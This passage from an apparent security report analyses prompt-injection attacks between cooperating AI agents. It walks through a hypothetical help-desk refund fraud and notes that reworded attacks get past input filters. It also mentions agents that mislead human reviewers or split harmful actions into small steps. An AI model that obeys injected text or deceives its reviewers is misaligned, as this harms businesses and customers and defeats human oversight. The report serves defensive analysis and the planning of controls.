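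The broad finding is still believable. Agents have caused a good deal of damage without an attacker's help, and deletions by coding agents are the largest group of serious cases. Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise after that, which it attributes to companies giving their agents wider permissions. More users and more press attention would also have produced more reports.

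### Why attacks may be missing from the record

None of the hostile attacks above passes the removal test. That could mean attacks that would pass it are rare, but several things would keep them out of the public record even if they were common.

For an attack to go on record, the victim has to notice it and keep evidence. At Ambient Code, the ordinary build log hid the reviewer's reasoning, and investigators could reconstruct the reviewer's refusal only because GitHub had kept a separate summary of the job. Showing that one agent influenced another takes still more detailed records. If the shop's log recorded only a refund and the name of the agent that paid it, the fraud would look like a mistake by the billing agent.

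Attackers also destroy evidence. In the March attack on Trivy, the attacker deleted earlier public discussion of the breach and flooded threads with spam, according to a later InfoQ article (2026). The faulty job at Trivy had existed since October 2025, but Robert notes that the maintainers checked one of their download services only back to December, so they might have missed an earlier attack on that service.

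A victim that does find evidence may keep it private, so the number of confirmed victims depends partly on which companies publish. Microsoft closed the attacker's proposed change within five minutes and made no public statement, so outsiders still can't tell whether the code ran. Datadog published its findings in a blog post, which raised the number of confirmed victims from three to four.

Surveys suggest that companies don't disclose most incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 47% of respondents had had a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. In another of its surveys, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, about two thirds had. At the 47% rate, 1,000 companies would have at least 470 incidents in one year, more than the 344 Cyera found in nearly three years of public reports from around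 the world.

This comparison is rough. The Alliance worked with companies that sell security for AI agents, and its respondents may count small mistakes that nobody would report publicly. The surveys also don't give the number of incidents that depended on one agent influencing another. But even if nine in ten of the reported incidents were trivial, many of the rest would still be missing from the public record.

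Attackers may also have had few opportunities. If few companies run systems in which an agent that reads outsiders' text can reach one with more authority, a lack of attacks shows little about what will happen when more companies run them. Attackers may have easier options, too. The person behind hackerbot-claw took over Trivy by exploiting an old, well-known mistake in an automated job, and didn't need to work out how one agent might persuade another.

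### What a record with no cases can show

A short calculation shows how much comfort the shop could take from an empty record. Suppose researchers followed multi-agent systems for a total of 1,000 deployment-years, for example 500 systems for two years each, and found no hostile agent-to-agent attack. If each deployment-year has the same probability p of an attack, independently of the others, the chance of finding none in n deployment-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

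(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 1,000, the upper bound is about 0.3% a year. If the true rate were higher, researchers would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one attack.

That assumes the researchers would learn of every attack. If victims detect and publish only a share d of them, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

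If d is 5%, the bound rises to 3 / (1,000 × 0.05), or 6% a year. At that rate, the 1,000 deployment-years would contain about 60 attacks. On average, three of them would become public, but there would still be a 5% chance that none did. The table gives the bound for other values of d.

| Share of attacks detected and published | 100 deployment-years | 1,000 deployment-years | 10,000 deployment-years |
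|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 15% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 60% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | No useful limit | 30% | 3% |

Both 1,000 and 5% are invented. Nobody has published a count of multi-agent systems in use from which to set n, and the surveys are too vague to estimate d. The calculation shows only how strongly the answer depends on these two numbers.

The 6% upper bound also assumes that the systems in the record resemble the shop's. Suppose the shop's system has a route from outsiders' text, through one agent, to another with more authority, but only one in ten systems in the record does. Then only 100 of the 1,000 deployment-years are relevant to the shop's risk. If victims publish 5% of attacks, its upper bound rises from 6% to 60%.

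Independence is another weak assumption, because a single campaign can hit many targets. Hackerbot-claw targeted at least seven projects in a few days, and a flaw in a popular agent framework could expose hundreds of companies at once. In an extreme case, the 1,000 deployment-years might come from ten groups of 100, each on a shared platform, where an attack reaches either the whole group or none of it. The record would then contain only ten independent observations. With perfect reporting, the exact formula would give an upper bound of about 26% instead of 0.3%.

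The rate must also stay the same over time. A record that ends in 2026 mostly covers a period when companies were still connecting their first agents and attackers were still learning how to exploit them. Some of last summer's attacks may not have been published yet, since Datadog took weeks or longer to describe what happened in February.

Each of these bounds is a limit on how high the rate could plausibly be, not an estimate of the rate. A bound of 6% is consistent with a true rate of 5%, but also with a rate of almost zero, so a shop that entered 6% in its budget as the expected rate could badly overstate the risk. The bound is useful for deciding whether the shop can safely wait for more evidence.

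A first confirmed attack would raise the 95% upper bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, or from 0.3% to 0.47% for 1,000 deployment-years with perfect reporting. It would affect the grade more, raising it to 5 if the harm was confirmed.

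## Which controls stop which attacks

Suppose a stranger submits a ticket containing an injection through the shop's public help desk form. The injection makes the support agent ask the retrieval agent for another customer's order, save a false note in the case file saying that a supervisor has approved a refund, and ask the billing agent to send £400 to a new bank account. The shop could stop this fraud at several points between the form and the bank.

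Yang and colleagues describe a defence by its path target (the attack route it breaks), what it can observe, how and when it can intervene, what it has to trust, and what the defender can still repair if the defence fails. The path target matters because an attack may have more than one route to the same harm. If the shop inspects every message to the billing agent but not the case file, the false approval can still reach the agent through the file.

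### Input filters

An input filter checks text before an agent reads it. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) built one for a system in which a planner divides work among agents that use tools and stored notes. The filter compares the meaning of each sentence with that of 20 known attack phrases. It blocks text that is too similar to any of them and cuts borderline text to its first two sentences. At the shop, the filter could check the ticket as it arrives through the form, and the support agent's messages before other agents read them.

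The filter can stop the ticket only if the wording resembles an attack it was built to detect. When the researchers reworded their attacks, 60% succeeded against one model with the filter on, compared with 63% without it. If the ticket gets through, the shop must assume the support agent may follow the instructions in it.

A company may also rely on a filter it doesn't control. In the same study, none of the 90 attacks in one group succeeded against a GPT-5 system without ChannelGuard, but Microsoft's Azure cloud service had blocked 54 of them. Hossain and colleagues call this "borrowed safety" because the protection may disappear when the company changes its model or provider.

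### A narrow identity for each agent

Each agent can have its own account, with only the permissions its job requires. The support agent's account can't make payments, and the retrieval agent's can read orders but not change them. These limits should also hold when one agent works for another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a retrieval agent that receives a summarising task and should not inherit the right to change records.

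If the agents have separate accounts, the ticket can't make the support agent pay the stranger directly, but it can still get the billing agent to make the payment as a confused deputy. Narrow permissions can also be risky in combination. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a credential for reading documents and sending email doesn't stop an agent from emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

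### Provenance that survives a summary

Ordinary software can label the ticket as outside text and copy the label to whatever an agent writes after reading it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system in which a summary inherits the restrictions on every record it uses, so paraphrasing does not remove them. At the shop, the refund request and the note in the case file would both carry the label, and the payment software would reject a refund based only on them.

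It is hard to decide how far a label should spread. The support agent reads tickets all day, so a cautious rule would label nearly everything it writes. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that such a rule could prevent much useful work, and that labels can get lost when models combine and rewrite text. If the label is lost, the request again looks to the billing agent like an ordinary one from another agent.

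*APPA* (2026) offers a compromise in which a temporary copy of the agent reads the untrusted text and can return only a fixed-format answer. At the shop, that might be an order number and a reason chosen from a list. This would prevent the stranger from passing on a claim about a supervisor, but the stranger could still supply another customer's order number.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) tested an information-flow defence called FIDES, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. With GPT-5.6-Terra, FIDES cut the success rate of injections that cascade between agents from 24.0% to 1.2%, and that of data leaks from 23.1% to zero. It made no clear difference to another set of attacks, which included collusion and impersonation and succeeded 7.6% of the time without FIDES and 8.5% with it. Across all the tests, FIDES reduced useful work by more than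 the researchers considered acceptable.

### Authority that shrinks at each handoff

A capability token is a signed permission that an agent must present before it can act. Under *AgentCap* (2026), an agent can pass on part of its authority by issuing a narrower token, but the software rejects any token that grants more authority than the agent has. The software also checks every signature in the chain back to the original token, and whether any token in that chain has been revoked. *SentinelAgent* (2026) requires the chain to start with a human user.

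The shop could issue each logged-in customer a token that allows refunds only on that customer's orders, and only to the card that paid. The stranger's ticket would have no such token, so the £400 payment would fail even if the injection had fooled all three agents. This works only if the payment software checks the token, because a fooled billing agent can't check it reliably. The shop can also limit how many times agents pass authority on. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a limit of zero forbids any handoff, and a limit of one allows a single handoff.

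The control fails if the first token is too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says there is no settled way to define a task precisely enough for software and clearly enough for users. Even with narrow tokens, two agents that each hold a valid token for the same £30 refund may pay £60 in total. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that narrowing permissions cannot determine which agent may spend the remaining money, so the shop also needs a shared record of what it has already paid.

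### Triggers that text cannot forge

The shop would have the same weakness as Google's adk-python repository if the billing agent treated the note in the case file as a supervisor's approval, because injected text can produce such a note.

Supervisors could give approval by logging in to the shop's own software and pressing a button, which would create a signed record of the order, amount and destination account. An agent compromised by prompt injection could write "approved" in the case file but could not produce the signature.

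This fails if an agent can press the button, for example because it shares a supervisor's login. It also fails if the signature doesn't cover the details of the refund, because an attacker could then attach an old approval to a new request.

### Human approval

The shop could hold any refund above £100 until a person approves it. The reviewer would need to see the original ticket and the destination account, because the support agent's summary might repeat the attacker's story. Truong-Le and colleagues warn in their review, *Agents of Chaos*, that agents can mislead reviewers with false explanations or divide a dangerous action into harmless-looking steps. The attacker might split the £400 into five refunds of £80, so the limit should apply to the total.

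Frequent requests also make reviewers less careful. *APPA* notes that mandatory approvals cause "approval fatigue" and make an agent less useful, which is a reason to keep them for actions the shop can't undo. If a tired reviewer approves the £400, the payment software will treat it as legitimate.

### Limits on who can contact whom

The software that carries messages can restrict each agent to a list of permitted contacts. This could stop the ticket from spreading to the delivery company's agent, and a tight enough limit could keep a self-copying instruction from reaching many agents. The restriction would not stop the £400 request, because the support agent has to contact the billing agent about genuine refunds.

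Kachuee and colleagues' results show the same limitation. Fixed checks on routes, message formats and agents' capabilities reduced the success rate of cascading injections only from 24.0% to 22.3%, which is within the margin of error. These tests did not simulate large outbreaks, where contact limits should help most. Contact limits also leave the shared case file open to attack.

### Linked logs

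If every message, note and payment that stems from the ticket carries its number, an investigator can trace the £400 back to the stranger and look for other actions the ticket influenced. These records matter because, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains, an untrusted source can cause unsafe behaviour even when the final text looks harmless. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a tool that looks for such influence after an agent has paraphrased or summarised the attacker's text.

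Logs help stop the payment only if a person or an automatic alert acts on them in time. Yang and colleagues also caution that a system that monitors every agent may concentrate sensitive data and control in one place, making it an attractive target.

### Quarantine, revocation and rollback

If the shop suspects the support agent, it can disconnect the agent, but the agent's earlier requests may still be pending. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the authority it can use at a given moment. The shop could apply this by suspending every refund that began with the support agent, without waiting for its tokens to expire. Revocation is harder if agents can create narrower tokens without contacting the original issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that researchers are still exploring how to revoke such tokens offline.

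The shop would then have to restore the case file to a version from before the ticket. Tamper-evident storage would not find the false note, because it only detects changes to existing entries, and the support agent wrote this note through the normal route. Restoring the case file would not remove any copies other agents have made of the note.

Yang and colleagues therefore separate containment from recovery. To recover, the shop has to find everything that came from the ticket, revoke any authority it gave, repair the records and check that the system is safe again. These steps don't guarantee that the bank will return the £400.

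### Other attacks the controls can interrupt

The same controls can interrupt attacks other than the refund fraud, as long as the people and software they depend on remain trustworthy.

| Control | Other attacks it can interrupt | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Self-copying instructions in familiar wording | That attacks resemble its examples |
| Narrow identity | Use of one agent's account to command another | The system that issues and checks credentials |
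| Provenance labels | Poisoned memory and leaks between agents | That all text passes through the labelling software |
| Shrinking authority | Requests relayed across MCP and A2A | The issuer's keys and the limits of the first token |
| Unforgeable trigger | False approvals of code changes | Whoever can activate the trigger |
| Human approval | Unauthorised share purchases | The reviewer's attention and information |
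| Contact limits | Self-copying instructions and unapproved remote agents | The software that carries messages |
| Linked logs | Any attack that an alert catches in time | Complete logs that the attacker can't change |
| Quarantine and rollback | Instructions that persist in memory or settings | The logs and a clean earlier copy |

### Few safeguards have strong test results

Truong-Le and colleagues found 452 safeguards in the literature up to July 2026, and 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had tested only 278 of these pairs. The reviewers rated the protection strong in 32 of those, partial in 107 and limited in 139. "Strong" meant that the safeguard addressed the core of the attack and left it little chance of succeeding under the tested conditions.

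The other 382 pairs are untested, so the safeguards may or may not work in those cases. The figures cover attacks on all kinds of agents, so they don't show how many of the 32 strong results involved agents influencing one another. They also depend on the reviewers' judgement. Before the reviewers agreed on a final list, one counted 412 safeguards and another 218, with 172 in common.

The lack of work on recovery is clearer. Of the safeguards, 247 are for prevention and 141 are for detection. Only 14 correct a compromised system, and two support recovery after an incident. These 16 make up 3.5% of the total, so only a very large counting error would change the conclusion. A shop that finds a false note in its case file will have little tested advice on how to clean up.

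### Three evaluations with groups of agents

Three evaluations from 2026 measured attacks on groups of agents with and without a defence. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) tested SecMAS, a rule for choosing among several agents' answers to the same question.

| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on ordinary work | Did the attacker adapt? |
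|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChannelGuard | 80% and 77% on two models | 3% and 10% | No change on 30 maths problems | Yes, and rewording largely defeated it |
| MAS-Guard | About 14% | About 5% | Within the researchers' limit | Not in the main results |
| SecMAS | Up to 100% | Nearly 0% | Similar to other rules | Yes, without success |

ChannelGuard's result is mostly evidence for filtering the user's message. When Hossain and colleagues removed that filter, attack success rates returned to 73% and 77%, but removing any one of the filters deeper in the system made little difference. The test was also small. The 3% success rate is one success in 30 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 17%.

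Kachuee and colleagues' headline result for MAS-Guard with GPT-5.6-Terra is a fall from 27.1% to 4.8%, a larger drop than the table shows. More than half of the attacks behind that result targeted single agents. The table averages results from only the four multi-agent benchmarks, weighted by the number of attacks in each.

MAS-Guard combines guards inside each agent with checks on the messages between agents. The guards alone reduced the rate of cascading injections only from 24.0% to 23.8%. Adding a model that checked whether each message suited the agents' roles reduced it to 12.0%. An organization that protects each agent separately could therefore miss many of these attacks. MAS-Guard also relies on the software that coordinates the agents being trustworthy, and it can inspect an outside company's agent only through the messages that agent exchanges.

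SecMAS scores each answer by its similarity to the answers closest to it, and chooses the one with the highest score. In a group of m agents with at most f malicious ones, it compares each answer with the m − f − 2 closest others. Wang and colleagues used groups of ten agents, two of them malicious, so SecMAS compared each answer with six others. Their attacker knew the scoring rule and could revise its answers over 15 rounds, but almost never succeeded.

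The shop could not use this rule for its vote because, with three agents and one malicious, m − f − 2 is zero, so there would be nothing to compare. The rule also assumes that honest agents usually give similar, correct answers. If a false note misled most of them, SecMAS would probably choose the answer based on the note.

Wang and colleagues' mathematical guarantee is weaker than their test results. Answers are scored by their similarity to the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. If two of ten agents are malicious and every honest answer scores at least 0.95, the guarantee is only that the chosen answer will score above about 0.49.

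Tests on single agents show how much a determined attacker can weaken a defence. *Kairos* (2026) reports that a defence that checks actions outside the model cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7% on a standard test, and from 52.4% to 8.8% on a different test with injections optimised against the defence.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that adaptive attacks did no better than standard ones against another out-of-band defence, succeeding 2.6% of the time compared with 4.2% for standard attacks. But on two applications, the defence roughly halved the number of tasks the agent completed under attack and required about 15 times as many model calls. The paper also notes that adaptive attacks have raised success rates from near zero to over 90% against defences that rely on the model itself.

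### How the shop can test its own controls

The shop should first define the harm as something it can verify, such as a payment to the wrong account in a test copy of its banking system. It can then run the attack on three versions of the help desk: one with the normal link between the support and billing agents, one without the link, and one with the link protected by the new control. Running the attack without the link repeats the removal test, with the same exception for attacks on a vote.

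Suppose the shop runs 200 malicious tickets through each version, with these invented results:

| Link between the agents | Wrong payments | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 60 of 200 | 24% to 37% |
| Removed | 0 of 200 | 0% to 1.9% |
| Protected | 6 of 200 | 1.4% to 6.4% |

The fraud depends on the link, and the control stops most of the fraud. If about 60 payments had still gone through with the link removed, protecting the link would not have helped. The number of runs also matters, because with only 20 tickets and no wrong payments, the confidence interval for the rate of wrong payments would extend to about 16%.

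The tickets should vary in wording and story, because 200 runs of one ticket would show only how reliably that ticket works. Staff should reset the case file between runs so a note from one doesn't affect the next. Yang and colleagues recommend recording the model, the settings, the state of the environment and the version of the software that judges success, so others can repeat the test. The shop should also run genuine tickets through the normal and protected versions to see how many legitimate refunds the control blocks.

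An attack may have succeeded even if the agent refuses in its final reply, so the shop should check the payment records, the case file, the agents' settings and any messages to the delivery company. It should then start a new session and check again, because a saved note may take effect days later. Chu found that none of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up across sessions.

Next, the testers should learn how the control works and rewrite their tickets to get around it. They should also switch off one control at a time to see which one is stopping the attack. If the provider's filter does most of the blocking, the shop should repeat the test whenever it changes provider or model.

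Recovery needs a separate test. Staff can plant a false note in the test system, let the agents use it for a few days, then time how long it takes a colleague who doesn't know where the note is to find and remove every copy.

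## How to set priorities when the evidence is uneven

A company has to choose controls for its agents before anyone knows how common attacks between agents are. Some security specialists would fix only what attackers are known to exploit. Others would repair weak designs before anyone exploits them, and a third group thinks ordinary security practice already covers the problem. These approaches often lead to the same first steps. Where they differ, a company can estimate how much loss each control would prevent and compare that with its cost.

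### Follow recorded exploitation

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue of software flaws that attackers have already used. Federal civilian agencies must fix these flaws by set deadlines. The case for this policy is that attackers use only a small share of the flaws that researchers find, so an hour spent fixing an exploited flaw usually prevents more harm than an hour spent fixing any other.

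Estimates of the share of CVEs (numbered entries in a public register of software flaws) that attackers exploit run from about 1% to 6%. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. That ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. Some of the 495 flaws were older, so the 1.4% is not the share of this year's CVEs that attackers will ever exploit. VulnCheck (2026), the company Garrity writes for, reports that attackers had exploited 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of that year. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites two older estimates, 2.6% from Kenna Security for 2019 and about 6% from the Cyentia Institute.

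The recent figures are lower partly because researchers now publish many more flaws. The number of CVEs rose 45% in six months, while newly exploited flaws rose 10%. Attackers will also find uses for some of the new CVEs later. Root Evidence (2026), a startup that sells security based on evidence of exploitation, concludes from similar data that organizations spend most of their effort on the wrong flaws. Both companies profit from this view, but the older estimates also support it.

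The main objection is that the record comes too late for the first victims. Attackers were trying to exploit a flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building agents, within 20 hours of a detailed advisory appearing on GitHub on 17 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 25 March. It listed another Langflow flaw nearly two weeks after researchers saw an attacker using it, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026). The catalogue also omits many flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoy machines, and only 12 of those were in CISA's catalogue.

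Predictions can only partly make up for missing evidence. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that 22.4% of the exploited flaws it studied had no EPSS score before the exploitation became known.

CISA no longer relies on the catalogue alone. Its June 2026 directive (CISA, 2026) sets deadlines by four factors: whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them. The table gives four of the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, all for flaws that give an attacker total control.

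| In the catalogue? | Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days, and check for a break-in |

An exposed flaw with no known exploitation can therefore be more urgent than a listed flaw on an internal machine. The directive is harder to follow than the table suggests. Garrity, whose company sells the missing ratings, says in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of CVEs have the ratings the directive relies on. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the guidance does not cover flaws with no patch.

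### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

A catalogue like CISA's could not include most of the weaknesses that let one agent misuse another. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for listing a flaw: it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and there is a clear remedy. If the shop's billing agent pays whenever the support agent tells it to, without checking, that weakness has no CVE number and no patch. ServiceNow said its agents were behaving as intended. A weakness like this would be ineligible for the catalogue even if attackers exploited it regularly.

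CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, including attacks on decoys, but excludes research and proofs of concept. An attack would need at least a 4 on the five-grade scale to enter its catalogue. No agent-to-agent attack has a grade that high, so a company that followed the first policy strictly would spend nothing on defending against them until a victim reported one.

The 1.4% figure also doesn't mean that attackers will ignore 98.6% of the named attacks on agents. A CVE is usually one flaw in one product, whereas relayed injection is a technique that could work on thousands of differently built systems. It is closer to SQL injection, which attackers have used for decades even though they ignore most of the individual flaws that allow it.

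The exploitation of software flaws is also easier to observe than attacks between agents. Each of 79 sources was the first to report at least one of the 495 exploited flaws, and many of these sources run sensors or decoys. Attacks between agents have no comparable network of sensors. Even for software flaws, the catalogues listed by GCVE's *KEV catalogs* range from 17 to 2,514 entries, so the record depends heavily on who keeps it.

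### Fix the design first

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, wants companies to reduce what attackers can reach to the few functions people need, an approach he calls "defensive minimalism". He argues, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets. Most companies faced only automated scans, so an unusual system was fairly safe. He says AI tools now let attackers study every company closely at little cost.

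This matters for multi-agent systems because each company connects its agents differently, and an attacker has to work out the connections. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes an attacker who used an AI agent in a campaign against more than 460 targets. When a target's restrictive settings blocked an attack on Langflow, the agent looked for flaws in other software. The settings closed one route, but the attacker could look for another with almost no effort.

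The heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have also called for secure design to become standard practice, according to ExecutiveGov's *Five Eyes Agencies Urge Leaders to Strengthen Cyber Resilience in AI Era* (2026). On prompt injection, David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system can't tolerate the risk that remains after careful design.

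The trouble with this policy is that a company can always find another weakness to fix. *Vulnerability Abundance* illustrates this with a program built to contain infinitely many vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which used AI to search for flaws, reported more than 23,000 findings. Garrity traced 126 of these to published CVEs and found that attackers had exploited one of the 126. This evidence is limited, because attackers may not know about the unpublished findings and developers may have fixed the published ones in time. But it still shows that a long list of weaknesses is a poor guide to what attackers will do next.

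Roth's supporters could reply that a good design change doesn't depend on predicting the attack. If no ticket can cause a payment without a signed approval, the shop doesn't need to know how the next injection will be worded. Removing an unused permission also takes almost no work. This reply works well for changes that close many attack routes at once, but less well for an expensive control that closes only one.

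### Treat it as injection and access control

In May 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI agents. According to CyberScoop, its main message is that agents do not require an entirely new security discipline, and that companies should apply principles they already use, such as giving each account only the access it needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that makes an agent download malware, which combines an old method of entry with prompt injection.

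The hostile incidents on record fit this view. Hackerbot-claw did its damage through badly configured automation. The Langflow flaw that CISA listed in July was a missing ownership check, which let any logged-in user run another user's workflow by supplying that workflow's number. The attacker then put a prompt into the hijacked workflows to get at the keys stored in them, but an ordinary ownership check would have stopped the attack before any model read the prompt. A company that already has people who manage access can start there, without buying a product made for multi-agent systems.

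But an ordinary access review would miss the support agent's power to get refunds paid, and in MAS-Guard's tests, guards inside each agent barely reduced cascading attacks. Injection and access control also don't explain the Hugging Face incident, in which the pressure came from other agents. The agencies seem aware of this, since CISA's summary of their guidance lists "emergent behaviors" and gaps in accountability among the new risks of connecting agents.

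A defender of the third policy could answer that the principles are sound and the review only needs to cover what each agent can get others to do. This is reasonable, but it concedes most of the objection, because few companies review access this way. Companies that cite the guidance as a reason to carry on as usual should also read its advice on tasks. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that agents should ideally do only low-risk, non-sensitive work, which rules out paying refunds.

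### List the routes, then estimate the losses

Under all three policies, the shop would start with the support agent. Attackers have already used prompt injection against agents that read public text, the support agent's power to request refunds is a design weakness, and narrowing that power is ordinary access control. The policies differ on controls such as message signing and quarantine, so the shop needs to estimate what each of those is worth.

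The first step is to list what each agent can reach, including through other agents.

| Agent | How outsiders' text reaches it | What it can do itself | What it can cause through others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Tickets from anyone | Reply to customers, write in the case file | Refunds, record searches, parcel redirections |
| Retrieval | Requests from the support agent, text in customer records | Read orders and personal data | Refunds based on false records |
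| Billing | Requests from the support agent, notes in the case file | Pay refunds | Little, unless its notes influence other agents |

The shop can cross out any route that nobody needs before it estimates anything.

For each remaining route, the shop estimates a low and a high annual probability and the loss if the attack succeeds. The formula given earlier for successful attacks per year can help it estimate the probability. The loss should include repairs, lost business and legal costs as well as stolen money, minus whatever the shop expects to recover. The value of a control is then:

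loss avoided per year = annual probability × loss × share of the loss the control removes

An attack with weaker evidence gets a wider probability range. For an attack with a grade of 5 on systems like its own, the shop might use a range whose top is three or four times its bottom. If all the evidence comes from laboratories, the top might be ten or more times the bottom. The shop can narrow the range using what it can measure, such as the number of hostile tickets it receives. It may need to widen the range for what it can't see, such as how well other companies protect the agents that exchange messages with its own.

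The evidence grade should not affect the estimated loss. If a fraudster empties the refund account, the loss is the same whatever grade the attack had. A team that lowers both the probability and the loss because the evidence is weak counts the same doubt twice, and will tend to neglect rare attacks that would do great damage.

### A worked example

Suppose an American retailer has a larger version of the shop's help desk, with dozens of agents that also exchange messages with suppliers' agents. All the numbers in this example are invented. The retailer estimates four risks:

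| Risk | Annual probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed injection | 5–20% | $400,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Self-copying instructions | 0.2–5% | $2,000,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| False identity | 0.2–2% | $400,000 | $800 | $2,500 | $8,000 |
| Attackerless harm | 5–30% | $100,000 | $5,000 | $12,200 | $30,000 |

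The middle case uses the geometric mean of each range, the square root of the product of the low and high estimates. For self-copying instructions this is 1%, five times the low estimate and a fifth of the high one. The ordinary midpoint, 2.6%, is 13 times the low estimate but about half the high one, so the high estimate would dominate it.

Relayed injection and self-copying instructions have the same grade, 3, but very different ranges. The retailer can test relayed injection on its own help desk, while self-copying instructions depend on how suppliers' agents behave. False identity has a lower grade than self-copying instructions but also a narrower range, because the retailer deals with only a few suppliers and has checked how each one connects.

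The retailer is considering three controls. Control A combines narrow identities with triggers that text can't forge. It costs $40,000 a year and removes 80% of the loss from relayed injection and 50% of the losses from self-copying instructions and from false identity. Control B, message signing, costs $30,000 and removes 80% of the loss from false identity only. Control C, quarantine and rollback, costs $20,000 and removes 60% of the loss from self-copying instructions and 30% of the loss from harm without an attacker.

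In the middle case, A avoids (80% × $40,000) + (50% × $20,000) + (50% × $2,500), or about $43,000. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Control | Annual cost | Loss avoided: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: identities and triggers | $40,000 | $18,400 | $43,300 | $118,000 |
| B: message signing | $30,000 | $640 | $2,000 | $6,400 |
| C: quarantine and rollback | $20,000 | $3,900 | $15,700 | $69,000 |

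In the middle case, A returns slightly more than it costs. It would lose $21,600 in the low case and gain $78,000 in the high case, so the retailer has a good reason to buy it but could still lose money.

B costs more than it saves in all three cases. It would break even only if the annual probability of a false-identity attack were about 9.4%, nearly five times the top of the range. Someone who favors fixing designs first might still want B because unsigned messages are a real weakness, but the retailer would get more protection by spending the $30,000 elsewhere.

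Whether C is worth its cost depends on how likely self-copying attacks are. If harm that occurs without an attacker is at its middle estimate, C repays its cost only if the annual probability of a self-copying attack is above about 1.4%. The middle estimate of that probability is 1%. If harm without an attacker is at the top of its range, the threshold falls to 0.9%.

These results assume that the costs recur every year. If the $40,000 for A were paid only once and the control lasted three years, A would avoid about $55,000 in losses over that time even in the low case. B would still not repay its cost in any of the cases.

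### Buying one control changes the value of the next

Adopting A halves the retailer's expected loss from self-copying instructions, which leaves less for C to prevent. If C removes 60% of the remaining loss, it avoids about $9,700 in the middle case, compared with $15,700 without A. Its break-even point for self-copying attacks rises from 1.4% to 2.7% a year.

The retailer should compare combinations of controls, because adding up each control's separate value counts some of the avoided loss twice. The table shows the loss avoided minus the cost.

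| Purchase | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A only | −$21,600 | +$3,300 | +$78,000 |
| C only | −$16,100 | −$4,300 | +$49,000 |
| A and C | −$38,900 | −$7,100 | +$97,000 |

The best choice is neither option in the low case, only A in the middle case, and both in the high case. The low and high cases are extreme because each puts all four risks at the same end of their ranges.

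The middle case also differs from the average. If a self-copying attack's probability is as likely to lie between 0.2% and 1% as between 1% and 5%, and is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each part, its average is about 1.5%. If the retailer averages every range this way, A avoids about $51,000 in losses a year and C about $22,000. C would then just repay its cost if bought alone, but after A it would avoid only about $13,000, less than its cost. A alone remains the best choice, but this average is a reason not to dismiss C permanently.

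The 60% figure depends on A and C working independently. C adds less if both mostly stop the same attacks, and more if it mainly helps with the attacks that get past A. Only a test with both controls on can show which is true.

### When more evidence is worth paying for

More evidence has financial value only if it could change what the retailer buys. B isn't worth $30,000 at any probability between 0.2% and 2%, so the retailer shouldn't pay for a study of false identity to decide about B if the estimate would stay within that range.

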